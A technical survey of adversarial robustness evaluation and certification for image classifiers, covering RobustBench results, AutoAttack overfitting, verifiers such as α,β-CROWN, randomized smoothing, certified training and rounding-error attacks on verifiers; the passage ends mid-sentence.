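In April 2026, the best RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a large network adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The record robust accuracy in late 2020 was 65.87%, about eight points lower. For ImageNet at 4/255, Bunzel gives the leading model in July 2026 a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%.

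For each model, RobustBench lists its accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. The 75.28% that Bunzel reports as the best on CIFAR-10 is one network's accuracy under AutoAttack. Further attacks reduced it to 73.10%, which put the network in second place.

### Overfitting to AutoAttack

When everyone uses the same test, developers may produce defences that score well on it without being more robust. The RobustBench maintainers acknowledge this risk and invite adaptive attacks on the leaderboard's entries, especially where AutoAttack's checks suggest that it has overestimated robustness.

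MeanSparse, the method behind the 75.28%, is a good example. It takes an adversarially trained network and removes small deviations of its internal features from their mean. This operation is flat near the mean, so it blocks part of the gradient. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards include three networks with and without it. The last column gives the result of APGD with BPDA's substitute gradients.

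| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain disappeared and the network ended up slightly below the original. A MeanSparse network also holds the ImageNet record of 62.12%, measured with AutoAttack, so that figure is probably a few points too high.

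Another entry adds a layer based on differential equations to an existing network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but images altered by APGD to fool the original network lowered this to 64.20%. The k-winners-take-all network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard flags AutoAttack's results for these two networks as potentially unreliable, but not those for MeanSparse, so the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that a result is reliable.

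Selection is enough to explain this, even if no developer deliberately tuned a defence to AutoAttack. If many groups try small modifications and publish those that raise the AutoAttack score, some of the published gains will come from modifications that hinder AutoAttack without making the model more robust. Such entries will tend to collect near the top of the leaderboard, where one or two points decide the ranking.

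The problem seems small for most entries. Of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 board, 16 have a best-known accuracy below their AutoAttack accuracy, and for ten of those the difference is less than 0.1 points. Those ten are networks whose developers had added another multi-target attack to AutoAttack. The two figures match for the other 82 models, but this may only mean that nobody has published a stronger attack on them.

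A stronger automatic test would help somewhat. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that adapts to its earlier results. Before running PGD at the first restart, it picks a random direction in logit space for each image and moves the image so that its logits change in that direction. It records which directions led to errors and uses similar ones more often at later restarts. It also stops attacking the images with the lowest loss, which are the hardest to attack, and uses the saved steps on the rest. On each of nearly 50 models, it reduced accuracy further than existing methods did, with about a tenth of the iterations on average.

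Despite its name, this attack is not adaptive in the sense of Athalye and colleagues, because nobody redesigns it for each defence. It could find better starting points against MeanSparse, but it would still rely on a gradient that the flat operation blocks. In the three MeanSparse cases, the gain disappeared only when someone changed how the attack computed the gradient.

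## Certificates of robustness

A certificate proves that no change within the perturbation budget alters a model's prediction for a particular image, so it holds against every attack that keeps to that budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, since the model may also be robust on images for which nobody has found a proof. A user can compute a certificate for a new photograph without knowing its label, but the certificate does not prove that the prediction is correct.

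There are two main ways to produce a certificate. One is to bound the network's output over all allowed images. The other, randomized smoothing, classifies many randomly noised copies of the image and takes the most common prediction.

### Interval propagation

To certify an image with label y, a verifier must show that the margin z(y) − z(k) stays positive for every wrong class k and every allowed change. Finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard, but a positive lower bound is enough, because the true minimum is then positive too.

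The simplest way to get a lower bound is interval propagation. Suppose that the budget lets one input x₁ vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and another, x₂, between 0.1 and 0.3. A neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ then has a lowest value of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and a highest value of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so its interval is [0.1, 0.5]. For a neuron with weights w and bias b, whose inputs have intervals with centres c and half-widths r, the rule is

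centre = w·c + b, half-width = |w|·r

The next operation is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It leaves [0.1, 0.5] unchanged and would turn [−0.2, 0.5] into [0, 0.5]. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives an interval for each logit. The image has a certificate if the lower end of the true class's interval is above the upper end of every other class's interval.

These intervals can be much too wide. If the next layer subtracts one copy of the neuron above from another, the result is always 0, but interval propagation gives [0.1 − 0.5, 0.5 − 0.1] = [−0.4, 0.4] because it treats the copies as if they could take different values. Neurons in a real network share most of their inputs, so the same error occurs throughout and grows with depth. A robust network can therefore easily fail to get a certificate this way.

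### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

A method called CROWN reduces this error by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. In the last example both copies are x₁ − x₂, so the subtraction gives exactly 0. A ReLU is not linear, but two straight lines can enclose it. If its input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1.

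Suppose that x can vary between −1 and 1 and that a small network has the margin

m(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 2x + 0.2

This is equal to |x| + 0.2, so the margin is never below 0.2. Interval propagation takes the worst value of each term separately and gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 − 2 + 0.2 = −2.8. With the straight lines, the bound is

m(x) ≥ 3αx − (1 − x)/2 − 2x + 0.2 = (3α − 1.5)x − 0.3

If α is 0 or 1, the lowest value of this expression is −1.8. If α = 0.5, the x term disappears and the bound is −0.3. An extension called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. Here even the best slope leaves the bound negative, so there is still no certificate.

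Branch-and-bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into cases. For x ≥ 0 the margin is x + 0.2, and for x ≤ 0 it is −x + 0.2. Both expressions are linear and at least 0.2 in their range, so the prediction can't change. In a larger network, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and splits on its sign. It drops a case once the lower bound on the margin is positive and splits the others further. Fifty undecided neurons could require 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵, so the bounds must be tight enough to rule out many cases at once.

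The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques. The β stands for a method that includes the conditions of each split, such as x ≥ 0, when calculating the bounds. The verifier runs on graphics processors and adds constraints called cutting planes to tighten the bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes another addition, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that the verifier has already settled. In one application to control systems, Clip-and-Verify cut the total running time by more than half.

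CROWN alone is an incomplete verifier, meaning it either finds a proof or gives no answer. A complete verifier, such as one using branch-and-bound, would eventually find either a proof or an adversarial example, but it often runs out of time.

The 2026 edition of the competition allows a rough comparison of the two types. One entry, SuperSimple, uses PGD to look for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs in the main track, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and 1,982. SuperSimple thus found nearly as many counterexamples but only about a quarter as many proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, since it ran without a graphics processor and the designers of several benchmarks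 had removed cases that plain CROWN could prove.

Tighter relaxations are another option, but they are slower. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) replaces the linear constraints with curved ones. For one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 1/255, this method certified 100 of 200 test images, compared with 98 for α,β-CROWN. It averaged about 305 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN.

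### Networks with a built-in bound

Some networks make certification easy by limiting how fast their output can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than Kd. If the margin between the true class and each other class has a Lipschitz constant of at most K in ℓ2 distance, an image whose smallest margin is m is certified against every ℓ2 change shorter than m/K. For example, a margin of 0.5 and K = 1 give a certified radius of 0.5.

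Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on K, but this bound is often far too high because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which would shrink the radius to about 0.0005.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this problem by building the network mainly from orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances exactly, so the product stays at 1. Ordinary convolutions don't preserve distances. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges does so only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign. Their network therefore combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some of its features.

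The certificate is computed directly from the logits, without a search. A developer can't inflate the radius by rescaling the logits. *LiST* (2026) points out that dividing the logits by a constant divides the Lipschitz constant by the same number. The margin shrinks equally, so the radius stays the same. Scale can affect an attack, however, because large logits can hide a network's gradients from it.

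### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any size, because it only needs the network's predictions. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. Their method turns an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to predict for x + noise

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. *RRISE* (2026) restates their theorem. If f predicts the top class with probability at least p, and p is above ½, then g makes the same prediction for every ℓ2 change shorter than

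R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A share p of the distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p), measured in standard deviations from the mean.

The formula for R comes from a worst case. An attacker who moves the image by a distance d also moves every noisy copy by d. The top class loses the most probability when f's decision boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the move. Its probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches ½ when d = R.

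With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. A move of 0.3 would reduce the probability to 0.75 at worst, so g's prediction would stay the same.

This radius gives a weaker guarantee in ℓ∞. A change of ε to each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ2 norm of √3072 · ε, or about 55ε. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.64/55, or about 3/255. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, it guarantees only about 0.4/255. Certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with the same noise would require f to predict the same class for about 99.975% of the noisy copies.

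Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by classifying many noisy copies of the image. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion, then gives a lower limit for p. Suppose that all copies get the same class, the confidence level is 99.9%, and σ = 0.5. With 100 copies, the lower limit is 0.933 and the radius is 0.75. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 1.9. The guarantee is probabilistic because an unlucky sample can make the limit too high, which should happen for at most one image in a thousand at this confidence level.

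The sampling takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* notes that Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies per ImageNet image. Certifying all 50,000 validation images this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the class probabilities and calibrates these predictions so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability.

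The original classifier must also work well on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods for ℓ1 budgets on CIFAR-10. With uniform noise and a budget of 0.5, a network with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of 10.2%, about the same as guessing. Training on noisy images raised this to 69.8%, but accuracy fell to 29.2% at a budget of 3. The paper's new method reaches 84.3% and 76.1% at these two budgets, but it replaces sampling with a locally linear approximation of the network, so these figures depend on how accurate the approximation is.

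### Certified training and its cost

Verifiers have great difficulty certifying networks from ordinary adversarial training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at 2/255 and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image. It certified none of the first ten images. They estimated certified accuracy at about zero, although with only ten images the true figure could be as high as a quarter.

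Certified training aims to produce networks that are easier to certify. It minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, usually from interval bound propagation (IBP), instead of the loss that an attack reaches. IBP gives an interval for each logit, and the bound is the cross-entropy loss with the true logit at the bottom of its interval and every other logit at the top. Suppose there are two classes, with the true logit in [1, 3] and the other in [0, 2]. The worst margin is 1 − 2 = −1 and the loss is log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. If training narrows the intervals to [2, 3] and [0, 1], the worst margin is 1, the loss is about 0.31 and the image has a certificate.

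Melis and colleagues report that training with linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with plain intervals, even though the relaxations give tighter bounds. They cite research suggesting that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and therefore harder to minimise.

IBP keeps the intervals narrow at a considerable cost in clean accuracy. Newer methods therefore mix it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimises

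α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss on a PGD image)

where α is now a weight chosen by the developer. SABR, another method, propagates intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example. The training loss in these methods is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This doesn't affect the certificates, because a verifier later checks the finished network over the whole allowed set.

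Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, replaces the adversarial part of the loss. The network learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives on clean ones. For CIFAR-10, they list the following results:

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (the teacher) | 88.67% | about 0% | 73.55% | about 0% |
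| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At 2/255, the newer methods improve on IBP in both clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, they recover about five points of clean accuracy but add less than one point of certified accuracy. AD-CERT's clean accuracy is still almost 20 points below its teacher's.

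A developer can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, or the reverse, by changing α. When Melis and colleagues lowered it on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that comparing methods at a single setting is therefore misleading. They tuned each method automatically to find its best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. Progress in recent years was much smaller than earlier papers had claimed, especially at larger budgets.

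### Certified accuracy in 2026

The highest certified accuracies in these studies are as follows. TinyImageNet is included because methods for ℓ∞ budgets have made little progress on the full ImageNet.

| Dataset | Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 in ℓ∞ | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 in ℓ∞ | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 in ℓ∞ | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% |
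| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 in ℓ2 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 in ℓ2 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 in ℓ∞ | MTL-IBP | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 in ℓ2 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 in ℓ2 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The MTL-IBP results come from the 2026 competition report. At 2/255, both accuracies are higher than those Melis and colleagues list for the same method, which supports the argument that earlier researchers had not tuned it well. SortNet is an older network with a built-in Lipschitz bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods the unquestioned leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Even so, 40% is far below the roughly 73% accuracy that the best networks keep under attack at this budget.

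The ImageNet results are for a small ℓ2 budget of 36/255, which allows an attacker to change only 1,296 of the 150,528 pixel values by 1/255 each. Randomized smoothing usually uses a larger budget of 1, for which LipNeXt needs a separately trained network. For ℓ∞ budgets, certified training of ReLU networks typically uses a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with a budget of 1/255.

Some certified accuracies are low partly because the verifier ran out of time. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained at 2/255 and tested with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. Robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wider one, so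 the wider network may well be more robust.

### The size of network that verifiers handle

Verifiers for general networks work with much smaller models than LipNeXt, which has up to two billion parameters. The 2026 competition included residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and allowed 100 seconds per image. Its vision transformers for CIFAR-10 had about 70,000 parameters, roughly a thousandth of the standard ViT-B. They were tested with a perturbation budget of 1/255, and their designers also replaced one type of normalisation layer with another.

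The largest image classifier was VGG-16, an older ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. Its 18 test cases ranged from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. Certifying a large network against changes to one pixel is much easier than against changes to all of them, so VGG-16's inclusion doesn't mean that verifiers can handle networks of this size at customary budgets.

In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. These totals are weak evidence about image classifiers, because many of the cases involved small networks for other tasks. Nearly a third of the cases came from a sentence-classification benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters.

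## Why surviving attacks is weaker evidence than a certificate

Two networks can have similar accuracy under attack even when the robust accuracy of one is known much more precisely. Melis and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on MNIST and tested them at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained network kept 93.83% accuracy and the one with certified training kept 94.64%. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved the second network robust on 93.98% of the images, so its robust accuracy lies between 93.98% and 94.64%. The verifier was run on ten images for the adversarially trained network and proved robustness on none of them, so that network's robust accuracy may be close to 93.83% or far below it.

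### From a failed search to an upper bound

The argument that a failed attack leaves a robustness claim open has four premises:

1. The claim covers every allowed change to an image.
2. One allowed change that causes an error refutes the claim for that image.
3. An attack tries only a tiny part of the allowed changes. With its standard settings, AutoAttack tries roughly 7,000 altered versions of a CIFAR-10 picture, out of about 10^3780 at a budget of 8/255.
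4. The model's answers on the versions tried do not determine its answers on the rest.

The first three premises hold for any image classifier, but the last depends on the model. For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change that an ℓ∞ limit allows, so if it fails, no allowed change can succeed. If the Carlini-Wagner objective, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong, were concave on the allowed set, every local maximum would be a global maximum. A slower attack that reached one without causing an error would then prove the image robust.

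A gradient attack can miss an error in a neural network. Suppose an input value x can vary from −1 to 1, and the true class leads by a constant margin except between 0.70 and 0.71, where another class leads. The gradient is zero outside that interval, so the attack succeeds only if it starts inside. A random start has a 0.5% chance of doing so, and twenty random starts all miss about 90% of the time. If the error also required a second input value to lie in an equally narrow range, the chance would fall to 0.0025% per start. A branch-and-bound verifier can't overlook the interval, because it must compute a bound for every part of the range before it reports a proof.

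For a whole test set, the two kinds of evidence combine as follows:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

All three figures must refer to the same network, images, norm and budget. A better attack can lower the upper bound, and a better verifier can raise the lower bound. The difference between the two bounds is the share of images for which nobody has found a proof of robustness or an adversarial example.

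### A narrow bracket on MNIST

In 2020 Huan Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST network that they had trained for certification. They reported 96.38% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it and accuracy fell to 93.96%. They also give the network's certified accuracy, which is 93.32%. Its robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.64 percentage points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images:

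| Status of the image | Number of images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any attack | 162 |
| Classified correctly, but AutoAttack found an adversarial example | 442 |
| Neither an adversarial example nor a proof | 64 |
| Proved robust | 9,332 |

If the developers' own attack had set the upper bound on robust accuracy, 306 images would have been undecided. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for 242 of them. Square Attack alone left 93.97% accuracy, while the best gradient attack left 94.88%. A tester who had run only that gradient attack would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 0.9 points without knowing it. The certificate would still have limited the possible error to 1.56 points.

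### The wider gap on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under the strongest known attacks, and the highest certified accuracy is 40.39%. The difference of 33 points is not the uncertainty about any one network, since the two records belong to different networks. The networks of Melis and colleagues help to separate the causes:

| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
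|---|---|---|
| Large network, adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% | Unknown |
| Seven-layer network, adversarial training | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Seven-layer network, certified training (AD-CERT) | 36.69% | 35.84% |

Accuracy under attack is almost 32 points lower for the second network than for the first. Both had adversarial training, so this gap reflects differences in size, data and training recipe, not certification. Certified training of the small network lowers accuracy under attack by another 5.3 points. The remaining uncertainty about the certified network is only 0.85 points. Most of the gap between the records therefore comes from comparing a very large network with much smaller or more specialised ones.

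Loose bounds are the main problem in certifying a network that was not trained for it. The bracket for the small adversarially trained network runs from about 0% to 41.99%. The lower end is near zero because the verifier ran out of time, not because it found adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed. A failed proof leaves the question open just as a failed attack does, so a certified accuracy of zero is not evidence that a network is vulnerable.

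When the brackets of two networks overlap, the bounds can't establish which is more robust. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, a certified training method that trains a network to match a teacher network's internal features. CC-DIST had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% versus 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% versus 65.20%), so its true robust accuracy could be higher or lower than AD-CERT's.

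### How much a failed attack counts for

Science rarely has proofs, and in principle a model that has withstood many strong and varied attacks is probably robust. How strongly a failed attack supports that conclusion depends on how likely it was to succeed if the image was vulnerable, meaning that the model classifies the image correctly but some allowed change causes an error.

Suppose that 30% of a model's correctly classified images are vulnerable. If an attack finds 90% of the vulnerable ones, the chance that an image which survives it is vulnerable falls to

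0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

Suppose 30% of inputs have an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation, and an attack finds one for 90% of those inputs. If the attack fails on an input, the chance that an adversarial example exists is still about 4%. If the attack succeeds on only 20% of the vulnerable inputs, that chance is about 26%. A second attack that also succeeds on 90%, and whose failures are unrelated to those of the first, would reduce the 4% to about 0.4%. But if both attacks follow the same vanishing gradient, the second failure adds almost no evidence.

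Networks with tight certificates make it possible to estimate the detection rate. In the MNIST network of Huan Zhang and colleagues, at most 506 images are vulnerable, since the other correctly classified ones have proofs. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for 442 of these, so it detected at least 87%. The developers' attack turned only about 200 correct answers into errors, so it detected at most 45%. The figures of Melis and colleagues allow the same calculation for AutoAttack on their certified networks:

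| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Images that AutoAttack broke | Images without a proof | Detection rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.72% | 97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4.21% | 4.87% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.82% | 14.13% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 17.00% | 17.85% | 95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.92% | 11.87% | 75% |

(Both percentages are shares of all test images, but exclude images that the network misclassifies without an attack.) These rates are minimums, because some of the images without a proof may be robust. They are good evidence that AutoAttack works well on networks of this kind.

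Estimates that stay stable for years are also evidence. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept about 46% accuracy under their own attack in 2017 and 44% under AutoAttack in 2020. In contrast, AutoAttack and then a longer run of Square Attack each greatly lowered the estimate for the k-winners-take-all network. But stability means little if nobody has tried a new kind of attack in the meantime. According to *Auto-ART*, its developers' attack for imbalanced gradients was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

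This kind of evidence can be enough to choose between models. The large CIFAR-10 network has 73.71% accuracy under attack, while the certified network has a certified accuracy of 40.39%. The large network's robust accuracy could be as low as 40.39% only if all known attacks together had found at most 37% of its vulnerable images, which is far below the detection rates in the table. The certified network also makes far more errors on clean images. Most users would reasonably prefer the large network, even though the evidence for its robustness is weaker.

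But these detection rates do not give an error bound for the large network. They come from small networks trained to have narrow intervals, and that training may also make them easier to attack. Measuring the rate on the large network itself would require knowing which of its images are vulnerable. Scionis and colleagues measure how close an attack comes to the best result from their pool of attacks, but an attack with a perfect score could still be far from finding the true worst case. They write that a high robust accuracy may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack.

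Random sampling can bound the share of the allowed set that a model gets wrong, but the robustness claim requires that there be no errors at all. If a model answers correctly on 100,000 random points in the set, a tester can be 95% confident that errors make up less than about 0.003% of it. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a region that spans half the allowed range of every pixel value makes up only 2^−3072 of the set, or about 10^−925, so random sampling would never find errors confined to such a region.

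Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoundnessBench* that networks can have adversarial examples that strong attacks miss. They trained 26 small networks on artificial data with 10 to 75 input values. For ten inputs per network, they chose a random point near a corner of the allowed set and trained the network to give a wrong answer there, while using adversarial training to teach it to answer correctly elsewhere. They aimed for only a small margin at the planted points because a larger one made the errors easier to find. For each input, they also trained on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds because the network otherwise tended to forget earlier ones.

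They then searched for adversarial examples using AutoAttack and using PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or up to five million gradient steps per input. Of the 260 inputs with planted errors, 206 survived every attack. In two of the networks, with budgets of 0.5 and 0.2, the planted points lay on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified point.

Ordinary developers don't plant errors, so this experiment doesn't show that hidden adversarial examples are common. But half of the method is ordinary adversarial training, which removes the errors that PGD finds and doesn't directly affect the others. PGD's failure, in particular, to find errors in an adversarially trained network therefore calls for some caution.

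### What a certificate leaves open

Certificates share many of the limits of attack tests. A certificate for one norm guarantees little under another. For example, a certificate for 8/255 in ℓ∞ guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, a small fraction of the customary ℓ2 budget. Most certificates do not cover rotations. Attack tests have an advantage here because a tester can search for errors under almost any kind of change, including changes that no practical method can certify.

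Certified accuracy also applies only to the images that someone has checked. A new image needs its own certificate, and a certified prediction may still be wrong.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) extend this last point in *Position*. They argue that developers describe a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, when it is actually a bound on the distance to the nearest image that gets a different prediction. An adversarial example can have a certificate too, if it lies deep enough inside the region of the wrong class. They give the example of a smoothed classifier that predicts the same class for every image with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, every image would get a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.34, although the classifier would be useless.

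Such a classifier would score only 10% on a benchmark with ten equally common classes, because certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. But a user sees only the prediction and its radius, not the true label. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a user can't tell from a certificate alone whether someone has attacked the image.

However, a certificate does rule out some attacks. Suppose an attacker changes an image x by a distance of at most ε to produce x′, and the prediction for x′ has a certified radius greater than ε. Then x lies inside the certified region, so the attack has not changed the model's prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this, so their criticism applies to attackers who make larger changes and to images that the model misclassifies without an attack.

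They consider larger changes a realistic danger because many certified radii are so small that a person would not notice changes well outside them. They also argue that certificates can help an attacker, who learns from the radius where not to search. This matters most if the model is otherwise secret, because a white-box attacker can usually compute the certificates anyway. They propose showing certificates only to trusted users.

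Cullen and colleagues suspect that certificates currently provide more "security theater" than security, since users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other precautions. They agree with the objection that an incomplete improvement is still an improvement, but think a false sense of safety could outweigh it. Another objection is that certificates are still a research tool for experts, who understand their limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that decisions about AI systems also involve people who are not experts. Neither answer rests on evidence about how users behave, and the paper calls for research on this.

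*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) had already argued the opposite. It defends robustness to norm-bounded changes as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, and certification as a way to end the cycle of new defences and new attacks. The two positions are mostly compatible, because a minimal requirement need not be sufficient. They differ mainly on how useful it is in practice to meet that requirement today.

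One way to make certificates more useful is to reject any image that lacks one at the required radius. By the argument above, this blocks every successful attack within the budget. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) offers this type of guarantee for ℓ2 changes. Its detector provably rejects every adversarial example within the budget, but also rejects some clean images. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method by Shumailov and colleagues, which is guaranteed to be right when it flags an image as adversarial but misses some attacks.

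There can be many false alarms. A user of LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 who accepted only predictions certified at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 would reject about 12% of the correct ones, and this budget is less than a third of the customary one.

A randomized smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f, so the developer also has to deploy g. If the developer uses f instead to save time, an attacker may find errors well within the certified radius. An attack on f alone also cannot refute a claim about g.

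### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to find adversarial examples for images that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had declared safe. Their attack works in three steps:

1. Darken a certified image gradually until the verifier can only just certify it. Making it darker by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
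2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the true class closest to losing its lead.
3. Make random changes of about 0.0000002 to small patches of that image, keeping those that reduce the lead, until rounding errors tip the prediction.

They tried this on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five common ways of computing the same network. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. Winograd, a fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes. Whether an attack succeeded thus depended on software and hardware that the verifier did not model.

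This is a serious flaw in a guarantee that should hold against any attacker, but it probably has little effect on certified accuracy. The attack needs a starting image at the edge of what the verifier can prove, and few ordinary test images are that close. Looser verifiers also have a safety margin, as with CROWN, which certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened versions.

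The danger is greater when the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with two outputs. One was a constant of 0.0000001, and the other was a neuron that should always be zero. CROWN proved that the neuron never became active, but rounding errors could push its output above the constant and change the prediction. Jia and Rinard note that multiplying the scores by ten million would make them look normal. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also constructed networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes.

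Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger budget than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, does not guarantee that the claim holds, because some networks magnify rounding errors far beyond that margin. A verifier can instead round every bound in the safe direction, but it must also allow for the rounding errors of the software that runs the network. If weights and activations are restricted to coarse steps, rounding the results removes the errors completely, but researchers have much less experience with training and verifying such networks.

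Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Zhou and colleagues used their 206 hidden adversarial examples to look for them, since any "proof" for one of these inputs must be wrong. They found false proofs from three of the four verifiers they tested:

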